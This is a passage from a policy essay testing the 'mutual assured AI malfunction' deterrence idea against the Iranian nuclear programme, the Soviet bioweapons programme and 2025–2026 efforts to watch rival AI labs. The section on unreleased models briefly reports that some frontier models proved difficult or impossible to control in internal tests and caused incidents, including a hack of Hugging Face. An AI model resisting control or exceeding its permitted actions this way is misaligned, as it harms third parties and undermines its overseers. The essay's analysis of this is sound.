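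They knew much less about Iran's intentions. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had complained that month that Iran's lack of cooperation prevented independent checks (UN News, *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, 2025). American intelligence agencies thought Iran had stopped designing a warhead in 2003, while Israel maintained that parts of that work had continued in secret.

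On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing stopped them. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

The June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an Institute for Science and International Security count reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran had been three to six months from a bomb beforehand and was nine months to a year away afterwards, a delay of about half a year, according to the Miami Herald's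 *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (May 2026).

The strikes gained so little time because the 60 per cent uranium probably survived, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* concluded. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on, and by the standard formula, uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work it needs to reach 90. If Iran's newer centrifuges each do five units of this work a year, as analysts commonly assume, about 170 of them could finish the uranium for one bomb in under a month. That is less than 1 per cent of the number of centrifuges the strikes destroyed. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a device around it, and *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) notes that the strikes also wrecked plants that did some of this work. Killing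 scientists may have slowed Iran further, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

### The war of 2026 and what inspectors can no longer see

The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. It withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. The two signed a new agreement in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled it in November.

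Inspectors later regained some access. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, completed on 27 February 2026, they had by then visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but none of the bombed ones. Commercial satellite images showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm what any of it was for.

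Iran had explained its refusal on 2 February, writing that normal inspections were impossible under continuing threats of attack and that an end to the threats would make further cooperation possible. The agency replied that Iran's legal duties did not depend on the threats ending. Iran may have been looking for an excuse, but its position also follows from Pauly's point about assurance, since an inspector's list of surviving equipment could be used to choose targets. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after a round of negotiations and two days before technical talks were due to begin in Vienna.

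A truce in April did not settle the conflict. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described the war as entering its seventh month in September and suggested that Iran's own case for building a nuclear weapon might be growing stronger. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and in May US intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, the same estimate as the summer before.

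Inspectors lost most of the access they had regained. In June and in the quarter that ended in November, they could visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The IAEA says it cannot give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It last had a reliable figure almost a year and a half ago.

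Attention has moved to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has put enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges there. According to *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges into the site since autumn 2025, but an attack would require proof of nuclear activity inside and new stocks of the American bombs that can reach deep tunnels. Inspectors could have established whether there was such activity. President Trump threatened in July to bomb the site anyway.

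### Is this a fair model for deterrence in AI?

In September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to American action against Iran, the United States had carried out one round of strikes, which seemed to have worked. The comparison partly holds, because both involve force against a project that has not yet produced a weapon, and in both the attacker cares more about stopping the project than about punishing anyone.

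Iran's nuclear programme, however, was far easier to observe than a software-only loop would be. Enrichment uses fixed equipment that inspectors can count and material that they can weigh, and building a plant takes years. An AI developer could start a loop on chips it already has and finish in months, and no international agency counts anything inside its laboratory. States had those advantages with nuclear programmes and still missed most of Iraq's before 1991, wrongly believed it had one in 2003 and lost track of Iran's uranium in 2025, so they should expect to do worse with AI.

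AI and nuclear projects would also recover from attacks in similar ways. The bombs destroyed most of Iran's centrifuges but not the uranium they had already enriched, which fits into a fairly small number of cylinders. Code and weights could likewise survive an attack on data centres. They can also be copied, and they are even easier to hide.

The strikes of June 2025 would just about pass Delaney's six-month test of an effective attack. A delay of that length might matter more in AI than it did in Iran, which had no competitor to overtake it, because a country six months behind in AI could use the time to catch up. But the country that had been ahead would then have the same reason to attack its rival.

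Deterrence is harder to find in the record. Israel and the United States threatened Iran for about two decades, and Iran kept enriching uranium. The threats may have discouraged it from taking the last step to a bomb, which inspectors would probably have noticed. If so, they deterred the step that was easiest for outsiders to see, whereas MAIM would need threats to deter a step in AI development that outsiders can hardly see.

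Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so other states could attack it repeatedly and did not need to find everything the first time. The United States and China could not do this to each other without risking nuclear war, so either would need to get much more right at the first attempt.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections. Iraq accepted them under force, after losing a war. In Iran, inspectors were already there before the bombing began, and most have been shut out since.

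## The Soviet biological weapons programme: banned work inside ordinary-looking buildings

Inspectors had a legal right to visit nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, gave them no such right. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for about twenty years, much of it in institutes and factories that looked civilian.

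### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had already given up its own weapons, proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection. The resulting convention still has no inspections or enforcement agency, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* points out, although the later treaty on chemical weapons has both.

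The convention also allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, because testing an anthrax vaccine requires growing anthrax. The same laboratory could therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its staff meant to do with the germs.

Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision partly to scientists led by the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for genetic engineering and thought a military purpose was the best way to get it. He also cites the high probability that the programme would stay secret. If he is right, Soviet leaders went ahead partly because they expected nobody to notice, as the rival does in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden investment.

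### Biopreparat

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and that civilian work was never much more than 15 per cent of any site's activity. The defence ministry's own laboratories probably employed another 15,000. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, gives the same combined total of 65,000. Some estimates of Biopreparat's staff are as low as 30,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme. The totals depend on what one counts, since some of Biopreparat's sites were only workshops or garages.

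Each institute had a layered cover story, which insiders called a legend. The outer layer was civilian research. Some staff learned that the institute also did secret work, but were told that it was defensive. Only people with a special clearance officially knew about the weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance, though many others probably guessed about the weapons. A foreign spy service that recruited a Vector employee at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of getting someone with the clearance.

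The factories were just as ambiguous, because making germs in bulk takes fermenters, large steel tanks that drug companies also use to make vaccines and antibiotics. Leitenberg describes seven or eight plants that the Soviet Union kept ready for wartime, which together could have started making thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year of an order. Before that order, satellite photographs would have shown little more than a factory.

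Few people in the West were looking for the programme. Davis, who later took part in the British effort to expose it, recalls that after 1972 governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their experts retire. As late as 1979, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the news reached the West through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which reported an accident that October. As more reports appeared in early 1980, American analysts went back to the satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound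 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

The analysts had held this evidence for months, but it meant little until somebody told them what to look for. Even then, it showed only that the army had responded to an emergency. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax was already present in the area.

In March 1980 American intelligence agencies concluded in their *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, since published by the State Department, that the military site had released more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require, and that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but didn't think the evidence showed that the site was still producing them.

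Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the evidence for the CIA and was sceptical. Most of the informants were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

The Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but investigators, including Meselson, found that the evidence did not support this. Wampler and Blanton think the episode probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk. If so, a false alarm about one weapon made it easier to dismiss a true alarm about another, a harm that the earlier formulas leave out.

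Russia let Meselson's team into the city in 1992. Autopsy samples showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

That settled where the anthrax came from but not what it was for. Meselson estimated that the site had released between a few milligrams and one gram, which could have come from legal defensive research. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as ten kilograms, which would point to a weapons plant. Fifteen years after the outbreak, even with access to the city, the estimates still differed by a factor of at least ten thousand.

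### Pasechnik's defection and the visits

Western governments learned the purpose of the work from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in late October 1989. He said the programme was about ten times larger than they had suspected and that its scientists were engineering new strains of germs.

Soviet leaders kept denying the programme. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that in January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested giving the Americans some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of Soviet denials, and the foreign ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors formally protested on 14 May. The next day, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading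 account of the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between then and July 1991 when senior Western officials pressed the Soviet leadership, without success.

He is certain that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme. But military officials also lied to Gorbachev about it, so he could not have reliably promised to end it even if he had wanted to. Pauly's assurance problem is usually about whether a government will keep its word, but in this case the leader may not have known enough to give his word.

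In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites that their hosts had chosen. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the visit from the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's second-in-command, escorted the visitors and later defected to the United States. He had the laboratories at two of the sites disinfected beforehand, told the bus driver not to hurry, and arranged long lunches with plenty of vodka and cognac.

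At Obolensk, a bacteria institute south of Moscow, Davis pointed to a building on a map that Alibek assumed came from satellite photographs. The building contained a chamber for testing explosive devices. The guide said that the light bulb had failed, and then tried to grab Davis's torch. When Davis shone it on the walls, he saw dents that looked like damage from explosions. The guide blamed the builders' hammers, forgetting that he was supposed to admit to the explosions and say that the institute was studying how to protect soldiers from germs, which would have been legal.

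Satellites had apparently found the right building, and a trained visitor had seen telltale marks, but the Soviets could still offer an innocent explanation. At Vector the visitors saw fermenters larger than any Western company would use to make vaccines. At Pasechnik's old institute they asked about a milling machine, and a deputy director told them it was for grinding salt. They left more suspicious than when they arrived, but they could not prove what the equipment was for.

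Russia admitted to the programme only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In February 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true. That April, he issued a decree committing Russia to the convention. In September, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to Britain and the United States, but its negotiators argued over the terms until the talks ended in 1996.

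### The American programme that didn't exist

Many Soviet officials thought the United States was cheating too. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek and Handelman write. According to Zilinskas, the KGB told scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

The United States had tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons programme. It let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks and turned laboratories over to cancer research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had barely begun, so the buildings were much as the army had left them. Anyone who still believed in a secret American programme could say that it had moved to universities and private companies, which no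 tour of a former weapons laboratory could disprove.

Starting in 1965, the FBI and the US Army made matters worse by feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that a secret American offensive programme was continuing. The White House found out and stopped this only in 1971.

The standard history, by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, suggests that false American messages may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the messages had not affected the decision to violate the convention. His interviews with former officials support this, and the messages do not appear in the Kremlin documents. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so their absence is weak evidence about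 a decision made in 1971.

In December 1991 Alibek went to the United States with a Soviet delegation to inspect four American sites. One member climbed on a laboratory bench and began removing ceiling tiles. Another ran up a water tower to check that it was a water tower. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the American programme, the delegation found a pile of grey powder. The Americans said it was salt for icy roads, and a colonel confirmed that it was salt by tasting it.

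Alibek noticed that part of the American test site in Utah had the same layout as a Soviet weapons plant he knew well. But he also saw rust, dust and an abandoned notebook from 1973, and concluded that the Americans had stopped their weapons work. His military colleagues saw the same things and thought the Americans were hiding the evidence well. Before the trip, Biopreparat's head had told one of the delegates to come back with evidence of American weapons, whatever he saw.

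Alibek came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials had known the truth. Zilinskas likewise thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known, and notes that Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money. So some people sincerely held the suspicion, while others found it useful. A foreign government would find it hard to tell the two groups apart, which matters because an inspection might reassure an official who is honestly afraid but would do little to sway one whose budget depends on the threat. The scientists believed the KGB's briefings because they had no way to check them.

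### How a software-only loop compares

A software-only loop, in which AI speeds up AI research without more chips, would be hard to assess for the same reasons the Soviet programme was. Chips can be used for AI research or ordinary computing with no outward change, just as fermenters can be used for weapons or civilian products, and only some insiders see the instructions and records that show the actual use. Davis's experience at Obolensk suggests that a single guided tour of an AI data centre would reveal little about what its chips were doing.

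In some ways a loop would be harder to detect. The Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of people, and it still took about fifteen years for a senior one to defect. A loop would involve far fewer people and would not release anything like the anthrax that first alerted outsiders to Sverdlovsk. Proof of the Soviet work's purpose was also proof of a treaty violation, but no treaty forbids a company to automate its own research.

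On the other hand, American AI laboratories guard their secrets far less well than a Soviet weapons institute did, and secret police don't watch their staff. A rival might therefore get an inside source sooner than the West did, which waited fifteen years for Pasechnik to defect.

The larger difference is time. The West heard Pasechnik's account ten and a half years after the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The slowest loop in the growth model took 950 days, so a watching state that was equally slow would learn the truth nearly eight years after the loop finished.

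Biological weapons also gave the Soviet Union no sudden, decisive advantage. According to Leitenberg, its bombers could spread germs over Europe or China but could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Davis and Alibek say that Soviet planners also prepared long-range missiles to carry germs. Leitenberg found no evidence that such warheads existed, and his later work draws on Kremlin documents that Davis and Alibek did not have. Even if the warheads existed, the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

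### What it cost not to know

The Soviet Union never used these weapons against the West, but the failure left Western countries exposed, because countries don't plan defences against weapons they don't know exist. Soviet scientists were developing strains that could defeat common antibiotics and vaccines, and Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the Soviet arsenal.

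It also meant that the Soviet Union faced no consequences for breaking the convention for most of two decades, which weakened the convention for everyone else. But earlier knowledge may well not have stopped the programme. The United States was not going to bomb laboratories in a nuclear-armed country, and once it could see the programme clearly, it protested privately. Those protests failed for more than a year, even though Gorbachev badly needed Western goodwill. Western leaders were also reluctant to weaken him. Earlier certainty might even have done harm by persuading Washington to restart its own programme.

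The Soviet case is a warning that MAIM cannot rely on good intelligence alone. From 1989 the United States and Britain could see the programme well enough, but they were not prepared to threaten much over it.

Russia has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission, and its official position under Vladimir Putin is that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the defence ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

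## What outsiders saw and missed of rival AI laboratories, 2025 to 2026

Western governments waited about fifteen years for a senior insider to explain the Soviet biological weapons programme. AI developers change far faster than Soviet institutes did, and the public record of 2025 and 2026 shows how well outsiders kept up with them. That record probably understates how much governments knew, because spy agencies seldom announce their successes. But no company in the record is known to have been secretly racing to build superintelligence, so outsiders had an easier task than they would have under MAIM.

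### The surprise at DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on standard tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

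The Cipher Brief, a national security news site quoted by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading American developers, said DeepSeek had surprised them. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on DeepSeek. That inference is based only on officials' public statements, and an agency could have written a warning that no senior official read.

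DeepSeek had published evidence of what R1 could do and what it was built on before the model surprised outsiders. It put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, two months before R1's release. On 26 December, nearly four weeks before the release, it published a long paper on V3, the model underneath R1, including what the training had cost. American analysts had similarly missed the meaning of evidence they already had on Sverdlovsk, holding the images for months before they knew what to look for. A company making a dash for the lead would publish nothing, so a government that missed the meaning of published work should expect to do worse against a silent rival.

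Many people also misread the cost of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this covered only the final training run, not its earlier research and experiments. Later in 2025 it put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

Willison (2025) records that Anthropic sent a writer a correction that spring, stating that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's final run was therefore perhaps four to nine times cheaper than an American competitor's from the same months, though it produced a somewhat weaker model. The saving is real but doesn't show that a few million dollars is enough to reach the frontier.

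Outsiders also couldn't tell from the cost how many chips DeepSeek owned. Alexandr Wang, one of the three who proposed MAIM, said on television in January 2025 that he understood the company to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it couldn't discuss because of American export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's computing complied with the controls. Wang's number could be wrong, but it doesn't contradict the 2,048, because a company can train a model on a small part of its hardware and use the rest for research. To estimate how soon the next model will come, a rival needs to know the size of the whole research effort, which DeepSeek's paper didn't give.

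### Outside estimates of Claude's training

Outsiders also tended to overestimate the computation used to train models at Anthropic, a company many of them study every day. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train and said that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic.

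*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of the size of the error. It reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the announcement, Nesov halved the hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. Part of the gap comes from how operations are counted, because chips can do more of them per second at lower precision.

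Outsiders can test a rival's public model, so they have a fair idea of how capable it is. But if they overestimate its training compute threefold, they underestimate how efficient the developer's algorithms are by the same factor. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that software improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the error hides about seven months of software progress.

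Anthropic's correction in 2025 also gave outsiders some warning of this. It said that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model, though Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger. That May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would have passed 10^26 operations by 2026. Kaplan's statement doesn't refute the projection, which covered every developer, but an outsider would probably have expected more of the ten to be Claude models.

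Bigger training runs don't reliably produce better models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithms. An analyst who ranked laboratories by the size of their training runs would have put xAI first.

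机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the essay, reports Kaplan's view that a developer which put no limit on its own research might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A rival could then make a dash without a giant training run, which would have been an obvious warning sign to other states. One commenter on backslashN's post concluded that covert projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, a proposal for a monitored pause in AI development. Nesov was more cautious, because whether they would be easier depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

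### A Chinese data centre seen from orbit

Outsiders did much better with hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) explain how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI bought high-resolution satellite images and identified the cooling equipment on each building. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers inside can draw.

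The buildings at Horinger look nearly identical, but Epoch left out those in one of the three zones because they had so few cooling units that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings able to supply about 286 megawatts to computers. Signs that three of the four were running included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in one image where fans had moved.

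Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data centre. Cottier and Bye estimated this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Their 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have far less computing power than Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The central estimate puts Horinger at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, and the range runs from about 3 to 12 per cent. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, reach a similar view of the whole industry, with Huawei producing roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

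The third building at Huawei's Horinger site was running by August 2026, but the public learned of it about three months later, when Epoch AI published in November. Governments with their own satellites can presumably find out sooner. Construction also gives years of warning. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects that it will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

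Analysts know less about who uses the chips and for what. Horinger probably serves many customers, and Huawei's documents describe its servers as suited to both training and running models. Epoch AI calls its estimates of each leading developer's compute use more tentative than its usual work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tallies China's chips and expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count of its own. It argues that Washington can't know how China is using its compute without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

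If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run gets 40 per cent of that in practice, the chips running at Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or between three and eleven weeks across Epoch's range. Given Kaplan's statement, a site with 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power could give a model as much training as most of the Claude models released in 2026 received.

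Whether the model would be as good depends on the developer's algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. China's chip shortage would still slow its AI research, since compute is, according to Kaplan, perhaps the most important resource for that work. But an American official would be wrong to take the satellite estimate as proof that no Chinese company could reach the frontier from Horinger.

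### Models that outsiders couldn't test

Released models are the easiest to study, but a developer's best model may not be among them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of whom said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

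Outsiders had some clues about unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models had also caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Like the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, these incidents revealed something to outsiders that its owners had kept inside.

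*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay by an outside researcher, had already estimated that the best public models could do tasks of a little over an hour with 80 per cent reliability, and the best internal ones tasks of almost two hours, but nobody outside the laboratories could check this guess.

Ten days after the Axios report, Anthropic published Kaplan's essay, which gave scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines the results of many tests. 机器之心 reproduced the scores.

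| Anthropic model | Status in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | released | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | released | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | released, the best public model | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | unreleased | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | unreleased | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | unreleased | 186.3 |

In September, Anthropic already had a model that outscored the best one available to the public in December. Its internal models improved by 10.5 points between August and November. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap between the November model and Fable 5.2 represents about two months of progress. The growth model's fastest loop took about 80 days, so a rival who judged Anthropic by its public models could miss most of such a loop.

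Comparing released models can understate the gap between countries. If the leading American companies have internal models about two months ahead of their products, and Chinese developers release their best models, the real gap is about two months wider than the gap between released models.

But Chinese developers may also hold models back, so the gap could be smaller. A Chinese official who relied on public comparisons might feel safer than they should, and so might an American who added two months to the gap they showed. Neither could correct the mistake by testing more public models.

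A spy who stole a laboratory's internal measurements could be misled too. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Laboratories guarded these numbers closely until Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's in November and Kaplan followed with Anthropic's. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 but scored 12 points less. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no comparable speed-up in its capability scores. An intelligence service with only the loss numbers might have raised a false alarm.

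### Copying through the front door

American developers have had a closer view of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic place limits on using it to build competing models.

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic published detailed evidence of Chinese copying more than a year later, although American agencies may have privately known more for much of that time.

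That evidence came from the company's own records, since it had served the requests. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had used internet addresses and other request data to trace more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It caught MiniMax while it was still copying, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

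Anthropic's detection of MiniMax is the earliest detection of a rival's work in the public record of these two years, but it is a poor guide to spotting a rival's dash to pull ahead. Anthropic noticed MiniMax because MiniMax had to use Anthropic's own servers. A company that had pulled ahead would have little reason to query its rivals' weaker models, so a government would lose this source of evidence when it needed it most.

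Anthropic's figures show how much copying took place but not how much it contributed to China's progress. That contribution affects how much outsiders should fear a Chinese dash. If copying explains most of the progress, Chinese laboratories will struggle to overtake the models they copy. If it explains only some, a government that attributed all the progress to copying would underestimate the laboratories' own research, much as Washington seems to have done before R1.

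### How much a determined state could learn

A foreign intelligence service can learn from more than test scores, because security at American companies has been weak enough for a single employee to take a great deal. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that, beginning in May 2022, Ding copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the systems that run them to a private account while working with companies in China. Google didn't find out until December 2023.

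Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they need not steal anything to know which ideas their former laboratory tried and which it dropped. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

Leaks happen on both sides. If more than two dozen people will discuss secret models with a reporter, a spy service with money and time can probably find one who will say more. In China, a transcript leaked of a talk by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes Liang's unusually specific remarks on DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and training, and on Huawei's machines. Chinese companies also publish many of their models.

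Sudden breakthroughs have been rare, too. Delaney argues that a sudden jump in ability would be surprising, given how steady progress has been. Even DeepSeek's R1 fits this view, since it matched a kind of model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. A state that followed the general trend would have been wrong about DeepSeek by months rather than years.

A state prepared to steal could probably learn which models a company had, who worked on them and roughly how good they were. It would have more trouble learning whether research was speeding itself up, because the evidence is hard to interpret even for people allowed to see it. When METR's evaluators studied this question inside Anthropic, the company left most of the evidence they had found most informative out of the published report because it could help other developers. A rival that stole that evidence would learn how to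 speed up its own research, so Anthropic could reasonably mistake monitoring for an attempt to steal its methods.

### What the record means for MAIM

The record supports MAIM as a way to deter a rival from reaching superintelligence by building new data centres, but counts against it where the rival uses chips it already has. Outsiders can find the largest data centres, estimate their size to within a factor of about two, and watch new ones go up, which is enough to support a threat against a construction project. On software, however, the public learned of R1's quality, the size of Claude's training runs and the strength of the hidden models from the developers or their staff, weeks or months after the fact.

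In the growth model, a warning that arrived two months late would still leave time for a five-month response to the 270-day loop, but it would come too late for any response to the 80-day loop.

As Arnold argued, China has a better chance than the United States of noticing a rival's dash in time. Since American companies are ahead, they are also more likely to make such a dash, which makes the threat more useful than Arnold's critique implies. To detect a Chinese dash, Washington would have to rely on satellites, published models and whatever Chinese insiders chose to leak.

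American laboratories may not stay so exposed. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights from theft. Better protection would close some of the channels that a rival now uses to follow Anthropic's research. The delay is hard to see from abroad because the same chips can run experiments and look just as busy. A Chinese analyst would have little evidence of the delay beyond the company's word, unless the outside evaluators working inside Anthropic could confirm it.

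## The AGI Rideout strategy and other plans that need less sight

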